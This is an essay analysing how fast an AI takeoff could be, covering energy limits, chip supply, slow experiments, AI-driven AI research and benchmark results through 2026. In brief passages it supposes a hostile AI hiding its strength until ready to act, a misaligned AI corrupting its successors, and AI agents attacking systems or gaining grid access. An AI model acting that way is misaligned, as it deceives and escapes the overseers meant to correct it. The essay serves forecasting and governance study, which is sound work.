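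Hotz thinks the brain is already "pretty close" to the limit, because evolution selects hard for efficiency. He estimates that today's chips use 10 to 10,000 times the minimum energy and expects them to reach the limit soon. If he is right, no ordinary computer will think using much less energy than a person does. When he raised this in the debate, Yudkowsky guessed that the brain uses about a million times the minimum and called Hotz's view biologically implausible.

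Hotz has since gained some support. Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, calculated that the brain computes at only 1.26 times the limit. They estimated from simulations of small spherical networks of neurons that a human brain can do 6.24 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) uses the same figures and gives the rest of the calculation. If each operation erases 128 bits, the minimum power is 2.37 watts. The brain consumes 15 to 20 watts and uses about 3 of them for computing and communication, which is about 1.26 times that minimum.

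The same formula and the same 3 watts can support either man, because the answer depends almost entirely on the number of operations. In 2020 Joe Carlsmith estimated for Open Philanthropy that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match a human brain. If that number replaces Ma and Guo's and nothing else changes, the brain runs at about 8,000 times the limit. If each operation also erases one bit instead of 128, the brain runs at about a million times the limit, which is Yudkowsky's figure.

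Measurements of real nerve cells favour Yudkowsky. According to *Brain activity and cognition*, Laughlin and colleagues found that blowflies use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules for each bit of visual information, roughly 17 million times the minimum. A calculation in *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) gives each nerve impulse enough energy for nearly eight billion minimum-energy operations. Results from a fly's eye may not apply to the human cortex, and energy use varies between kinds of neuron. But Hotz would be right only if these measurements were misleading by a factor of millions, so he is probably wrong.

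Who is right hardly matters for takeoff. The Landauer limit restricts what a computer can do with each joule, but an AI company can buy far more energy than a body can get from food. Even if no machine ever beats the brain's efficiency, a one-gigawatt data centre that matched it could do as much thinking as 50 million brains. Hotz himself suggests that evolution stopped at our brain size because a bigger brain used too much power for our ancestors' way of life, but a data centre isn't limited by food.

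Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, make the much stronger claim that superintelligence would need far more power than exists. They started from a supercomputer simulation of 10 million mouse-brain neurons, which drew 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours to reproduce one second of activity. After scaling this up to a human brain and correcting for the slowness, they estimated that biological brains are 2.7 × 10¹³ times more efficient than computers. By that estimate, an AI three times as capable as one person would need about 10¹⁵ watts, some 800 times US generating capacity.

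Their estimate assumes that no shortcuts will work, so a machine must do as much computation as a detailed simulation of neurons. That is like estimating an aeroplane's fuel use from the energy needed to simulate a bird feather by feather. At the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips on 1.9 gigawatts, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth. At OpenAI's ratio, all the AI chips sold by then would need about 22 gigawatts, less than 2% of American generating capacity. Machines using no more power than this now do expert work in mathematics, so shortcuts evidently work for at least some kinds of thinking.

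### Counting the world's machines

The supply of chips is a more serious constraint. Hotz's main evidence for a slow takeoff is that machines have far less computing power than people. In *A Person of Compute*, written as geohot (2023), he had defined one person as 20 petaflops (20 million billion operations a second), the output of 64 Nvidia A100 chips. By that measure, eight billion people have 160,000 zettaflops, a zettaflop being a million petaflops. He put all the machines in the world at 2 zettaflops, so their computing power would have to grow 80,000-fold, or double a little over 16 times, to match that of people. He estimated that factories were adding about half a zettaflop a year and called that a doubling every four years, so catching up would take about 65 years.

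Hotz's earlier post doesn't fit that date. In April 2023 he assumed that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two years, and concluded that in 24 years $100 billion, his figure for the cost of the International Space Station, would buy computing power equal to all of humanity's. (His doubling rate gives 29 years.) Either way, one machine would match humanity around 2050, nearly forty years before the date his August count implies for all the machines on Earth combined.

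Machine computing power has also grown much faster than Hotz assumed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts AI chips in H100-equivalents, comparing each chip's peak speed on paper with an H100's. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s, or about 20 zettaflops, though not all of those chips were installed yet. Hotz's estimate of one person's computing power equals about 20 H100s, so the chips sold matched about a million people. AI chips alone came to ten times what Hotz had counted for every machine in the world 28 months earlier. A four-year doubling time would have brought the total to only about 3 zettaflops over those 28 months. Humanity's lead in computing power had shrunk from 80,000-fold to 8,000-fold.

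The table shows how long both gaps take to close at different growth rates.

| Growth rate | Doubling time | Years to close an 80,000-fold gap | Years to close an 8,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotz's assumption in 2023 | 4 years | 65 | 52 |
| 2.6-fold a year, the latest rate from Epoch AI | 8.7 months | 12 | 9 |
| 3.3-fold a year, the average since 2022 from Epoch AI | 7 months | 9.5 | 7.5 |
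| 4-fold a year | 6 months | 8 | 6.5 |

The often-quoted six-month doubling time is for the compute used to train individual models since the early 2010s, as Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The world's stock of chips is growing more slowly, and its growth has slowed. According to Epoch AI, new capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The latest rate is the better one to use, and at that rate the gap closes about nine years after the end of 2025.

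Estimates of the brain's computing power that differ by a factor of tens of thousands change the date when machines catch up by only about 12 years. If Carlsmith is right that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to match a brain, one H100 roughly equals one person, and machines catch up in about six years at the latest growth rate. Ma and Guo compare a brain to about 78,000 modern chips, which puts the date about 18 years away.

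Money is a bigger obstacle. AI companies and their suppliers will spend close to $1 trillion on chips and data centres in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and the computing power a dollar buys grows about 30% a year. For the stock of compute to keep growing 2.6-fold a year, spending would have to double every year. It would reach $128 trillion in 2033, more than the world economy now produces in a year. The nine-year figure therefore holds only if AI makes the economy grow much faster in the meantime. If spending stayed at $1 trillion and chips kept improving at the same rate, machines would need nearly thirty years to catch up. Hotz was wrong about the growth rate, but he was right that growth in compute depends on factories and budgets, which better algorithms can't quickly expand.

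His comparison is still weak evidence about whether a takeoff could be sudden, since machines don't have to match all of humanity to become dangerous. Hotz assumed that people and computers work together about equally well. When he brought up humanity's larger total in the debate, Yudkowsky agreed with the arithmetic but called it misleading because people combine their thinking poorly. By Hotz's measure, OpenAI alone had the equivalent of about 84,000 people at the end of 2025, all able to work day and night on whatever the company chose.

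In one of Gan's scenarios, AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly all intellectual work in 18 months, while compute grows only eightfold. The rest of the acceleration comes from better AI speeding up AI research, an effect Gan builds into the model and fits to the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. The scenario shows only that such a fast takeoff wouldn't need an impossible number of chips, not that it will happen. Whether AI research could speed up that much without more compute for experiments is a separate dispute.

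New construction could add little during a takeoff of a few months, since the power capacity of the largest single data centre doubles only about every 10 months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A sudden takeoff would therefore have to rely mostly on a compute overhang, meaning existing computing capacity that AI has not yet fully exploited.

### Waiting for results

The argument from slow experiments rests on Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much speeding up one part speeds up the whole machine. If a fraction s of a job can't go any faster and the rest goes k times faster, the whole job goes 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k) times faster. However large k becomes, this overall speedup can't exceed 1/s. If 10% of research time can't be shortened, research can go at most 10 times faster, and if 30% can't be, at most about 3.3 times.

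Suppose a new battery takes ten years to develop. Engineers spend nine years designing and analysing, and one year charging and discharging test cells to see how fast they wear out. An AI that does the design and analysis 1,000 times faster finishes that work in just over three days, but the battery still takes about a year to develop. If the wear tests take three of the original ten years, the battery takes about three years even with the AI.

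This is hard to reconcile with the fast view that Cotra described, in which AI produces centuries of inventions within weeks. Fitting two centuries of research into four weeks requires a 2,600-fold speedup. By Amdahl's law, the work that can't be sped up would have to be less than 0.04% of the total, or about a month in two hundred years. Drug trials and wear tests take up a much larger share than that today.

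But Amdahl's law applies to a job with a fixed list of steps, and a clever researcher can change the list. An AI might run a thousand tests at once, pick the few that matter, replace some with simulations, or learn more from old results. When Hotz and Yudkowsky discussed AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, Hotz stressed that it had learned from past measurements rather than reasoning from the laws of physics. Yudkowsky replied that past data was all it had needed, with no new experiments. Both points are true. AlphaFold shows that existing data can hold a great deal that people have missed, but it could only learn because biologists had spent decades measuring proteins.

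Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, gives the most careful version of the argument in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). He points out that Archimedes was brilliant but could not have discovered relativity, because he lacked centuries of mathematics and measurements. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. Luuk expects a superintelligence to face similar waits, which would slow any explosion in its abilities.

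To see how much intelligence helps, Luuk simulated an agent that improves a system by testing one idea after another. The agent's intelligence, β, is the chance that it picks the best available idea instead of choosing at random. Every test takes the same time, regardless of the agent's intelligence. If a fraction r of the ideas are good, the agent picks a good one with probability β + (1 − β)r. Luuk gave a superintelligence β = 0.9 and an ordinary researcher β = 0.1. The superintelligence has no advantage if every idea is good, and finds a good one about 8 times as fast if only 1% are. Its advantage can never exceed 0.9/0.1, or 9.

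Luuk argues that a fast takeoff requires both a large gain from intelligence and a short total time, and that these conditions tend to conflict. In the easiest simulation, the superintelligence finished only 1.8 times as fast as the ordinary researcher, because even random choices mostly worked. When three-quarters of the ideas were useless, its advantage rose to 7.5 times, but this was because the ordinary researcher took much longer. The superintelligence itself took 13 steps, up from 12. Intelligence helps most when the search is hard, but in the physical world a hard search usually means slow experiments as well. When each test took 100 times as long, even an agent that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 when tests were quick.

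The speed limit of 9 is not firm, because it depends on the choice of 0.1 for an ordinary researcher. When Luuk compared the superintelligence with a much weaker agent, the limit rose to 100 and the measured gain to 55. The time the tests take is better evidence against a sudden takeoff, but the simulated agent runs its tests in sequence, and an AI with a thousand laboratories might finish much sooner. Luuk also acknowledges that the model leaves out reasoning without experiments and the use of earlier discoveries to make new ones.

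Luuk also defines "fast" narrowly, as minutes to a couple of weeks, and counts months to years as slow. If each breakthrough takes several months, Bostrom's takeoff of days is impossible, but one lasting a year could still happen and would leave little time for corrections.

Luuk makes an exception for digital work, where a program can test thousands of ideas at once, each in a fraction of a second. Luuk accepts that an AI that needs only computers to gain power could move fast, and recommends putting "physics in the loop", for instance by having a critical system refuse to act until two people have turned physical keys. In the simulations, such checkpoints cut the superintelligence's advantage in digital work from 8.6 times to 2.8, because it wasted so little time elsewhere that waiting at them took up most of its time. Luuk prefers these controls to limits on how intelligent AI may become.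 Someone can therefore cite slow experiments as a reason to let AI become more intelligent and still want strict rules about what it may access.

### Problems too hard for any mind

Hotz expects that even a superintelligence won't be able to crack the secret keys of AES, the standard method of encrypting data, because intelligence can't shorten the search for them. He thinks people should accept that many other searches are nearly as hard, such as designing tiny diamond robots correctly on the first try.

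His claim about the keys is well supported. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A computer at the Landauer limit that erased just one bit for each value would need the output of a gigawatt power station for about 30 years to try them all. The same search for a 256-bit key would take more than 10²² years of the Sun's entire output. Greater intelligence would not reduce the energy these searches need, but a clever attacker could still look for a flaw in the encryption method or steal the key from somebody's computer.

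Designing a robot differs from searching for an AES key because a designer can usually learn what to change from a molecular machine that almost works. A key that is wrong in a single digit gives no clue to the correct one, so guesses can't improve on one another. Most engineering is like robot design, which is why engineers succeed without trying every possible design.

Hotz told Yudkowsky that nanobots were a hard search problem, and when Yudkowsky repeatedly asked why, Hotz answered that nobody could do it. When Hotz later called self-replicating machines a pipe dream, Yudkowsky offered bacteria as a counterexample. Bacteria copy themselves from ordinary chemicals, and evolution produced them slowly, without any intelligence. But they are a different kind of machine from diamond robots and don't prove that such robots are possible, so Hotz could fairly ask for better evidence. Yudkowsky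 thought his case didn't need nanobots, though, and he said an AI would not have to be godlike or solve quantum theory to kill everyone.

### What AI did without a laboratory

In 2026 AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, some of which had defeated the best researchers for decades. This badly weakens the argument from hard searches. Mathematicians have to find a proof among an enormous number of possible arguments, and for most of that time anyone could have pointed to these problems as examples of how little extra intelligence can achieve. Hotz said that nanobots were hard to design because people can't design them, but after 2026, people's failure at a task is poor evidence that a machine will fail at it too.

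The change was also quick. According to Epoch AI, 25% of new mathematics papers posted online in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April. In August, 6% credited AI with a substantial part of the research. Some of the rise may come from mathematicians becoming more willing to admit using AI.

The argument from slow experiments has held up much better in 2026. Luuk's argument is weakest in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof without waiting for anything in the physical world. But Luuk adds that a theorem gives nobody physical power until someone builds something with it, so success in mathematics doesn't show that AI can speed up a drug trial. In biology, 17% of papers acknowledge using a language model, but a biologist who used one to write code or edit text still had to wait for the cells to grow.

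Physical limits therefore slow one part of a takeoff. They make it very unlikely that an AI could go from a server farm to working nanobots in a week, as Hotz said when he debated Yudkowsky. But they do much less to stop AI from improving quickly at mathematics, programming or breaking into computers. An AI can do great harm without inventing anything physical if the dangerous machinery already exists. Luuk describes a powerful system protected by weak permissions as a disaster waiting to happen. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July without needing a laboratory.

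Some evidence suggests that harm from AI grows more slowly than its digital abilities. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos found no detectable increase between June and September 2026 in the share of American adults who had faced a cyber incident, although AI models were getting much better at cyberattacks. Defenders use AI too, and attackers still need a reason to attack. But the polls measure crime against ordinary people, so they would probably miss an AI quietly gaining access to a power grid.

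In the correction model, slow experiments give people more time only if an AI has to run them before it becomes dangerous. If it must build a new weapon before it can overpower anyone, people might notice and stop it during the months it spends on tests. Slow tests wouldn't delay an AI that can do enough damage with stolen passwords.

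## Could AI research done by AI cause a sudden jump?

Slow experiments would delay an AI that designs better AI much less than one that designs batteries or drugs. Most AI research happens on computers, and a company can copy an improved program onto all its chips almost at once. In 2008, Yudkowsky based his case for a foom on this loop of AI improving AI. By 2026, the leading companies were openly trying to build it, and people had begun to measure how close they were.

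### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips and an AI that can do everything its human researchers do. It sets copies of the AI to work on better software, such as ways to train and run models with less computing power. When they double the software's efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many copies, which then look for the next doubling. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call this a software-driven intelligence explosion if it produces years of progress in months or less.

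The loop can also fade, because researchers find the easy ideas early. In computer hardware, farming and drug development, keeping progress at the same rate has taken more and more researchers. So the outcome depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than the problems get harder. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, so the next doubling arrives sooner if it takes less than twice as much work as the last one. If it takes more than twice as much, progress slows and the loop fades.

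Economists express the same condition using r, the "returns to research effort", which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, holds steady if r is 1, and slows if r is below 1.

The table shows three rounds on each side of that threshold, starting with 1,000 AI researchers. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, about as long as software improvements now take to double training efficiency, according to Chan and colleagues.

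| Round | AI researchers | Months, if each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last (r = 1.7) | Months, if each takes 3 times as much (r = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 2.5 | 10.1 |
| All three | | 10.4 | 21.4 |

In round 1, 1,000 researchers put in 4,500 researcher-months. Round 2 needs 6,750 researcher-months in the faster case, which 2,000 researchers finish in 3.4 months, and 13,500 in the slower case, which takes them 6.8 months. The two cases don't look very different after a year, but by the tenth round a doubling takes ten days in the faster case and more than fourteen years in the slower one.

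Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used past progress in three areas of AI research to estimate r, and their central estimates fell between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues use the averages behind those figures to calculate what would happen after AI had taken over all AI research. Each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings would take about 17 months, compared with 40 months at today's steady pace, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today.

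These estimates are modest evidence against the gradualists. All three central values are above 1, but two of the 90% intervals extend below 1, one as far as 0.38. The data come from years when companies were buying chips very quickly, so some of the gains credited to software may have come from hardware, which would mean r is lower. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make to a model after its initial training, and including them would make r higher. Economists have tested formulas like these on growth of a few per cent a year, so nobody knows whether they hold at several hundred per cent.

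Switching to AI researchers could itself be a large step, even before they build better AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate around 10 trillion tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person up to a day. Dividing the two gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands of people that leading companies employ. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's models. With that many researchers, some would also hinder one another's work.

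### How long one round takes

Under the formula behind the 17-month figure, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would fit into the seven weeks after the ninth, which is impossible. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces the error to the formula's treatment of improvement as continuous, as if every small gain fed back into research at once. In practice, someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can help build the next one. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calls the time this takes the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations and nuclear chain reactions.

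If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only so many rounds fit into a year. Each round adds a finite amount, so growth can't become infinite in a limited time, however large the gains. That would require rounds to shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a limited time. This would happen if each round took half as long as the last, since rounds of two years, one year, six months and so on take four years in total. Rounds that keep getting shorter are not always enough, because one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on add up to an unlimited time.

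Training a leading model can take three months or more. If every round takes at least three months and brings one doubling, nine doublings take about 29 months instead of 17, which removes about half the time the loop would have saved. This minimum is the best mathematical argument for gradualism, and it is stronger than Verdon's point about the speed of light because it takes effect much earlier.

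Ord's argument still doesn't rule out a sudden takeoff, because it limits the number of rounds but not how much each one improves AI. If every three-month round made AI ten times as capable on some scale, a year would make it 10,000 times as capable. Developers can also improve an existing model without training a new one. Ord notes that some improvement loops take decades, such as inventing a new generation of chip-making machines, while others take seconds, such as rewriting the software that surrounds a model. He expects the very short loops to run out of gains quickly if nothing else about the model changes.

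Ord thinks the most plausible explosion would have several phases. At first AI improves at the pace of human researchers. Then AI takes over more of the work, each round of improvement gets shorter, and growth speeds up. Once the rounds can't get shorter, growth settles at a constant but much higher rate, and progress eventually levels off. Verdon's "one big exponential" would describe the fast phase quite well, but people living through it would probably call it sudden.

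The generation time also affects how many chances developers have to fix a fault. In 2026 a correction cycle took roughly four months. If a new generation arrives every three months, a faulty model will already have helped to build its successor by the time developers fix the fault. Ord warns that a single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every later system. He suggests that governments might require companies to report their generation times. Regulators would then know how much time they had.

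### Are chips the bottleneck?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and in a software-only explosion the number of chips stays the same. Gradualists can therefore accept that AI will soon do the thinking in AI research and still expect progress to stall, because there would be too few chips to test the ideas of millions of AI researchers.

How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how well extra researchers make up for scarce compute. If it is above 1, a large enough workforce can get around the shortage, perhaps by choosing experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, the shortage caps progress however many researchers are added. At zero, research needs researchers and compute in fixed proportions, so extra researchers add nothing when compute is scarce.

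The size of the speedup depends heavily on this number. Suppose researchers and compute matter equally to begin with, and the number of researchers grows a hundredfold while compute stays the same. Research then goes about 35 times as fast if the elasticity is 2.6, but not quite twice as fast if it is 0.5. In the second case, no number of extra researchers could make it more than twice as fast.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper compared with researchers' wages. If the companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, the two are good substitutes, and the size of the increase gives the elasticity.

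Their basic calculation gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would easily allow an explosion. They then considered the possibility that researchers need experiments close to the size of the leading models, not just compute. Those models keep growing, so each useful experiment costs more every year, even though computing power gets cheaper. On this assumption, the elasticity came out at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

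Evidence from the same companies over the same years supports both sides. The disagreement is about whether a small experiment can show what will work in a very large model. Some methods for predicting large models from small ones already exist, and better research might improve them. But some ideas help much more in large training runs than in small ones. One example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

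The data can't settle the question either. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute each company spent on research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company spent on training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption weakens the −0.10 estimate most, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. Accelerationists who cite the compute bottleneck have a reasonable argument, but the bottleneck has not yet been measured.

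Chan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They review four things that might slow the loop, and think the evidence suggests that diminishing returns would not stop an explosion. They call the evidence on compute mixed. They accept that the loop probably can't take off if experiments have to grow in step with the largest models. Better software wouldn't help in that case, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and final training runs by the same proportion.

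Data is another possible limit. After 2028, the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress, so models will have to learn more from their own attempts. That works where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, programming and much of AI research, but less well in biology. Tasks that are hard to automate need not prevent an explosion if automation spreads fast enough, but nobody has data on which tasks those will be. The review found no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress.

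Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion is possible but that productivity gains so far are too small to start one. Their group includes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies are trying to automate this work, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have long warned about it. People who disagree about how companies should behave can therefore agree that the loop might work.

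### How much research AI could do by late 2026

Inside AI companies, AI's share of the work grew quickly. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote a few per cent of the code that Anthropic approved in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that its AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol for the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna. Anthropic stressed in June that full self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor without help, had not happened yet, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*.

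Writing code is only part of research. Someone also has to decide which experiments to run and what the results mean, a skill that researchers call taste. Better taste eases the compute bottleneck, because a researcher who needs half as many experiments can use half the computing time.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured that skill on its own, using eight new AI research problems, such as choosing the best training text from a huge, messy collection, and 24 human experts. Each model or person designed experiments, and the same AI coder carried them out, so programming ability made no difference. Everyone had 40 hours on a single H100 chip. Compared with the best human attempt on each problem, Claude Opus 5.5 used its computing time 2.3 times as efficiently, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per attempt, compared with about $9,000 for a human expert.

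The growth in the models' efficiency is more striking than its current level. Efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since. Of everything measured in 2026, this trend looks most like the start of a feedback loop, but it could equally come from ordinary improvement in the models.

However, in the same study, the models' scores for the quality of their final answers, ignoring computing time, doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. The models are reaching good answers much sooner, but the quality of their answers is not improving any faster than before. Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for ideas that were not already in the literature and found none in 540 of the models' final submissions or in about 1,600 more experiments from the best attempts. The human experts didn't invent anything in 40 hours of computing time either, so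 this is weaker evidence against AI than it sounds.

The problems also had a clear score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

#### Research without a score

In October 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye 2026) reported a harder test, in which Epoch AI examined whether AI could discover a new training method by itself. Epoch AI picked a recent human invention, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and gave the problem to models that had never seen the paper describing it. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars, but their best attempts achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement.

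Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, went further and asked an AI agent to write whole papers. They took the main question from each of two research teams' unpublished papers and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and more for computing. The original researchers graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

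The agents did all the programming without help. They proposed research directions much like those the human teams had chosen, but dropped them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats instead of changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

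Opus 4.8 also took TasteVal, so its results on the two tests can be compared. On problems with a score, it used computing time about 84% as efficiently as the best human expert. On open questions, where it had to decide what would count as an answer, experts rejected its work outright. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* distinguishes between shallow and deep improvements, which helps explain this difference. It gives the example of Muon, a training technique that people developed in 2024, which cut the training time of a small language model by 21%. In January 2026 an AI system made a piece of code for protein research run more than 15% faster than the best human versions. Experts on the code said that the system had used a strategy similar to theirs and executed it better.

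Gradualists can fairly cite these results. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, expect AI to speed up narrow work such as making models cheaper to run, but doubt that this will lead to explosive progress. If the remaining work stays slow, it limits the overall gain (Amdahl's law). Kapoor and Narayanan note that they are known for this view and that it may have influenced their research. Two papers is also a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them.

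The more serious problem for gradualists is that later models may succeed where AI failed in mid-2026. Opus 5.5, released after the model that Kirgis and colleagues used, is almost three times as efficient on TasteVal. In November METR, a research group that tests what AI agents can do, reported in an update that abilities relevant to AI research and development were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). But that same autumn Epoch AI gave six models some of its own staff's work, and none of them, not even the two most capable, met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

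Developers may also find judgement harder to train than programming, because even experts disagree about it. Anthropic built a test that asked which was better in each of 92 pairs of research proposals, and estimated that human researchers agreed with the test's answers 77% of the time. A model can practise mathematical proofs against a checker that is always right, but no such checker exists for choosing a good research question.

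### How long would the jump last?

Forecasters usually count takeoff from different starting points, so their numbers are hard to compare. The table sets out four estimates.

| Forecast | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI that could do all of them | about 3 years |
| Cotra (2025) | AI that automates AI research | Superintelligence beyond human control | possibly a year or less |
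| AI Futures Project | AI that fully automates coding | AI that outdoes top experts at nearly all intellectual work | 1.5 years |
| Chan and colleagues (2026) | Full automation of AI research | Progress ten times as fast as today | about 1.5 years |

Gan gives the AI Futures Project's figure, which assumes that companies go at full speed with no regulation. That figure and Cotra's rest mostly on the forecasters' judgement. Chan and colleagues calculated theirs from past data, but didn't account for possible shortages of compute or data. All four figures are much longer than the days or weeks of a classic foom, but far shorter than the 50 or 100 years that Cotra's reasonable accelerationists expect.

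New measurements can change such forecasts substantially. Jaffe and Sherburn put their 3-month trend into the AI Futures Project's model, using forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's August 2026 settings. The chance that better taste alone would make each doubling of research speed take less time than the last rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the trend will continue and that AI is improving at choosing problems as quickly as at choosing experiments. The Epoch AI test and the two rejected papers give reasons to doubt the second assumption.

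They also put their result into an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, which asks when progress could sustain itself without more people or chips. If AI directs all the research, progress sustains itself for most of the plausible values. If a third of research spending still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only for the upper half of those values, and for none of them once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. A takeoff could therefore stay slow while companies still need people for a modest part of the work, then speed up sharply once they don't. Observers could easily mistake the slow period for evidence that no speedup was coming.

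In the correction model, an 18-month takeoff gives developers a 59% chance of fixing a fault. AI might improve those odds by finding faults and writing repairs itself, but people and institutions have to do some of the work, and they don't speed up with the software. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that once AI can stand in for human researchers, a century of technological change is likely to happen in ten years. Decision-makers would then have a tenth of the time to respond to the same changes.

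## Has AI progress since 2022 been gradual or sudden?

Forecasts of how long a takeoff will last can't be checked yet, but the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 offer some evidence about whether gradualists or their opponents understood AI progress better. That evidence is limited because both sides expected many of the same developments.

### What each side expected

In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky found it surprisingly hard to identify predictions about the next five years that they disagreed on. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano expected steady growth and Yudkowsky expected steady growth followed by sudden death, so their forecasts match until the end. Steady progress so far would therefore rule out only predictions that a jump would already have happened.

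A huge leap from one leading model to the next would still be evidence against Christiano's view. He attributed past leaps to neglect. He thought AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, could be far ahead of earlier programs because too few people had been interested enough to fill in the steps between. He expected far fewer such leaps if trillions of dollars went into AI, and that money is now arriving.

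Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about AI that does AI research. Christiano argued that before any AI is great at improving AI, there will be one that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky replied that the mediocre one might come only a month earlier, or even an hour. Scott Alexander took Christiano to mean that the mediocre stage had already begun with Codex, an early coding model from OpenAI. Five years later, AI writes most of Anthropic's code but still fails at open-ended research. The mediocre stage has therefore lasted far longer than a month, which is the clearest point in Christiano's favour so far.

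Economic output is a weaker test because flat output could mean either that AI hasn't got very far or that Yudkowsky is right. He expected regulators to hold back useful products and thought a hostile AI might pretend to be weaker than it was until it was ready to act.

### Computing power and the length of tasks

Training compute had been doubling about every six months, but the largest training runs may recently have stopped growing for a while. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo) guessed that no company had yet used much more compute on one model than OpenAI used on GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. The guess is very uncertain because companies keep these figures secret. If it is right, the size of training runs shows no sudden jump.

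Abilities nevertheless improved faster. METR, a research group that tests AI agents, publishes the best-known measure, which it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It gives AI agents more than a hundred software tasks and rates each task by how long a human expert needs to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. The length refers to the expert's time, so a model with a two-hour horizon may not work for two hours itself.

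In early 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest update in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the horizon grew almost 50-fold in a little over a year and a half. At the pace METR originally measured, it would have reached only five or six hours.

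The doubling time has shortened. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), and the latest from Faisal.

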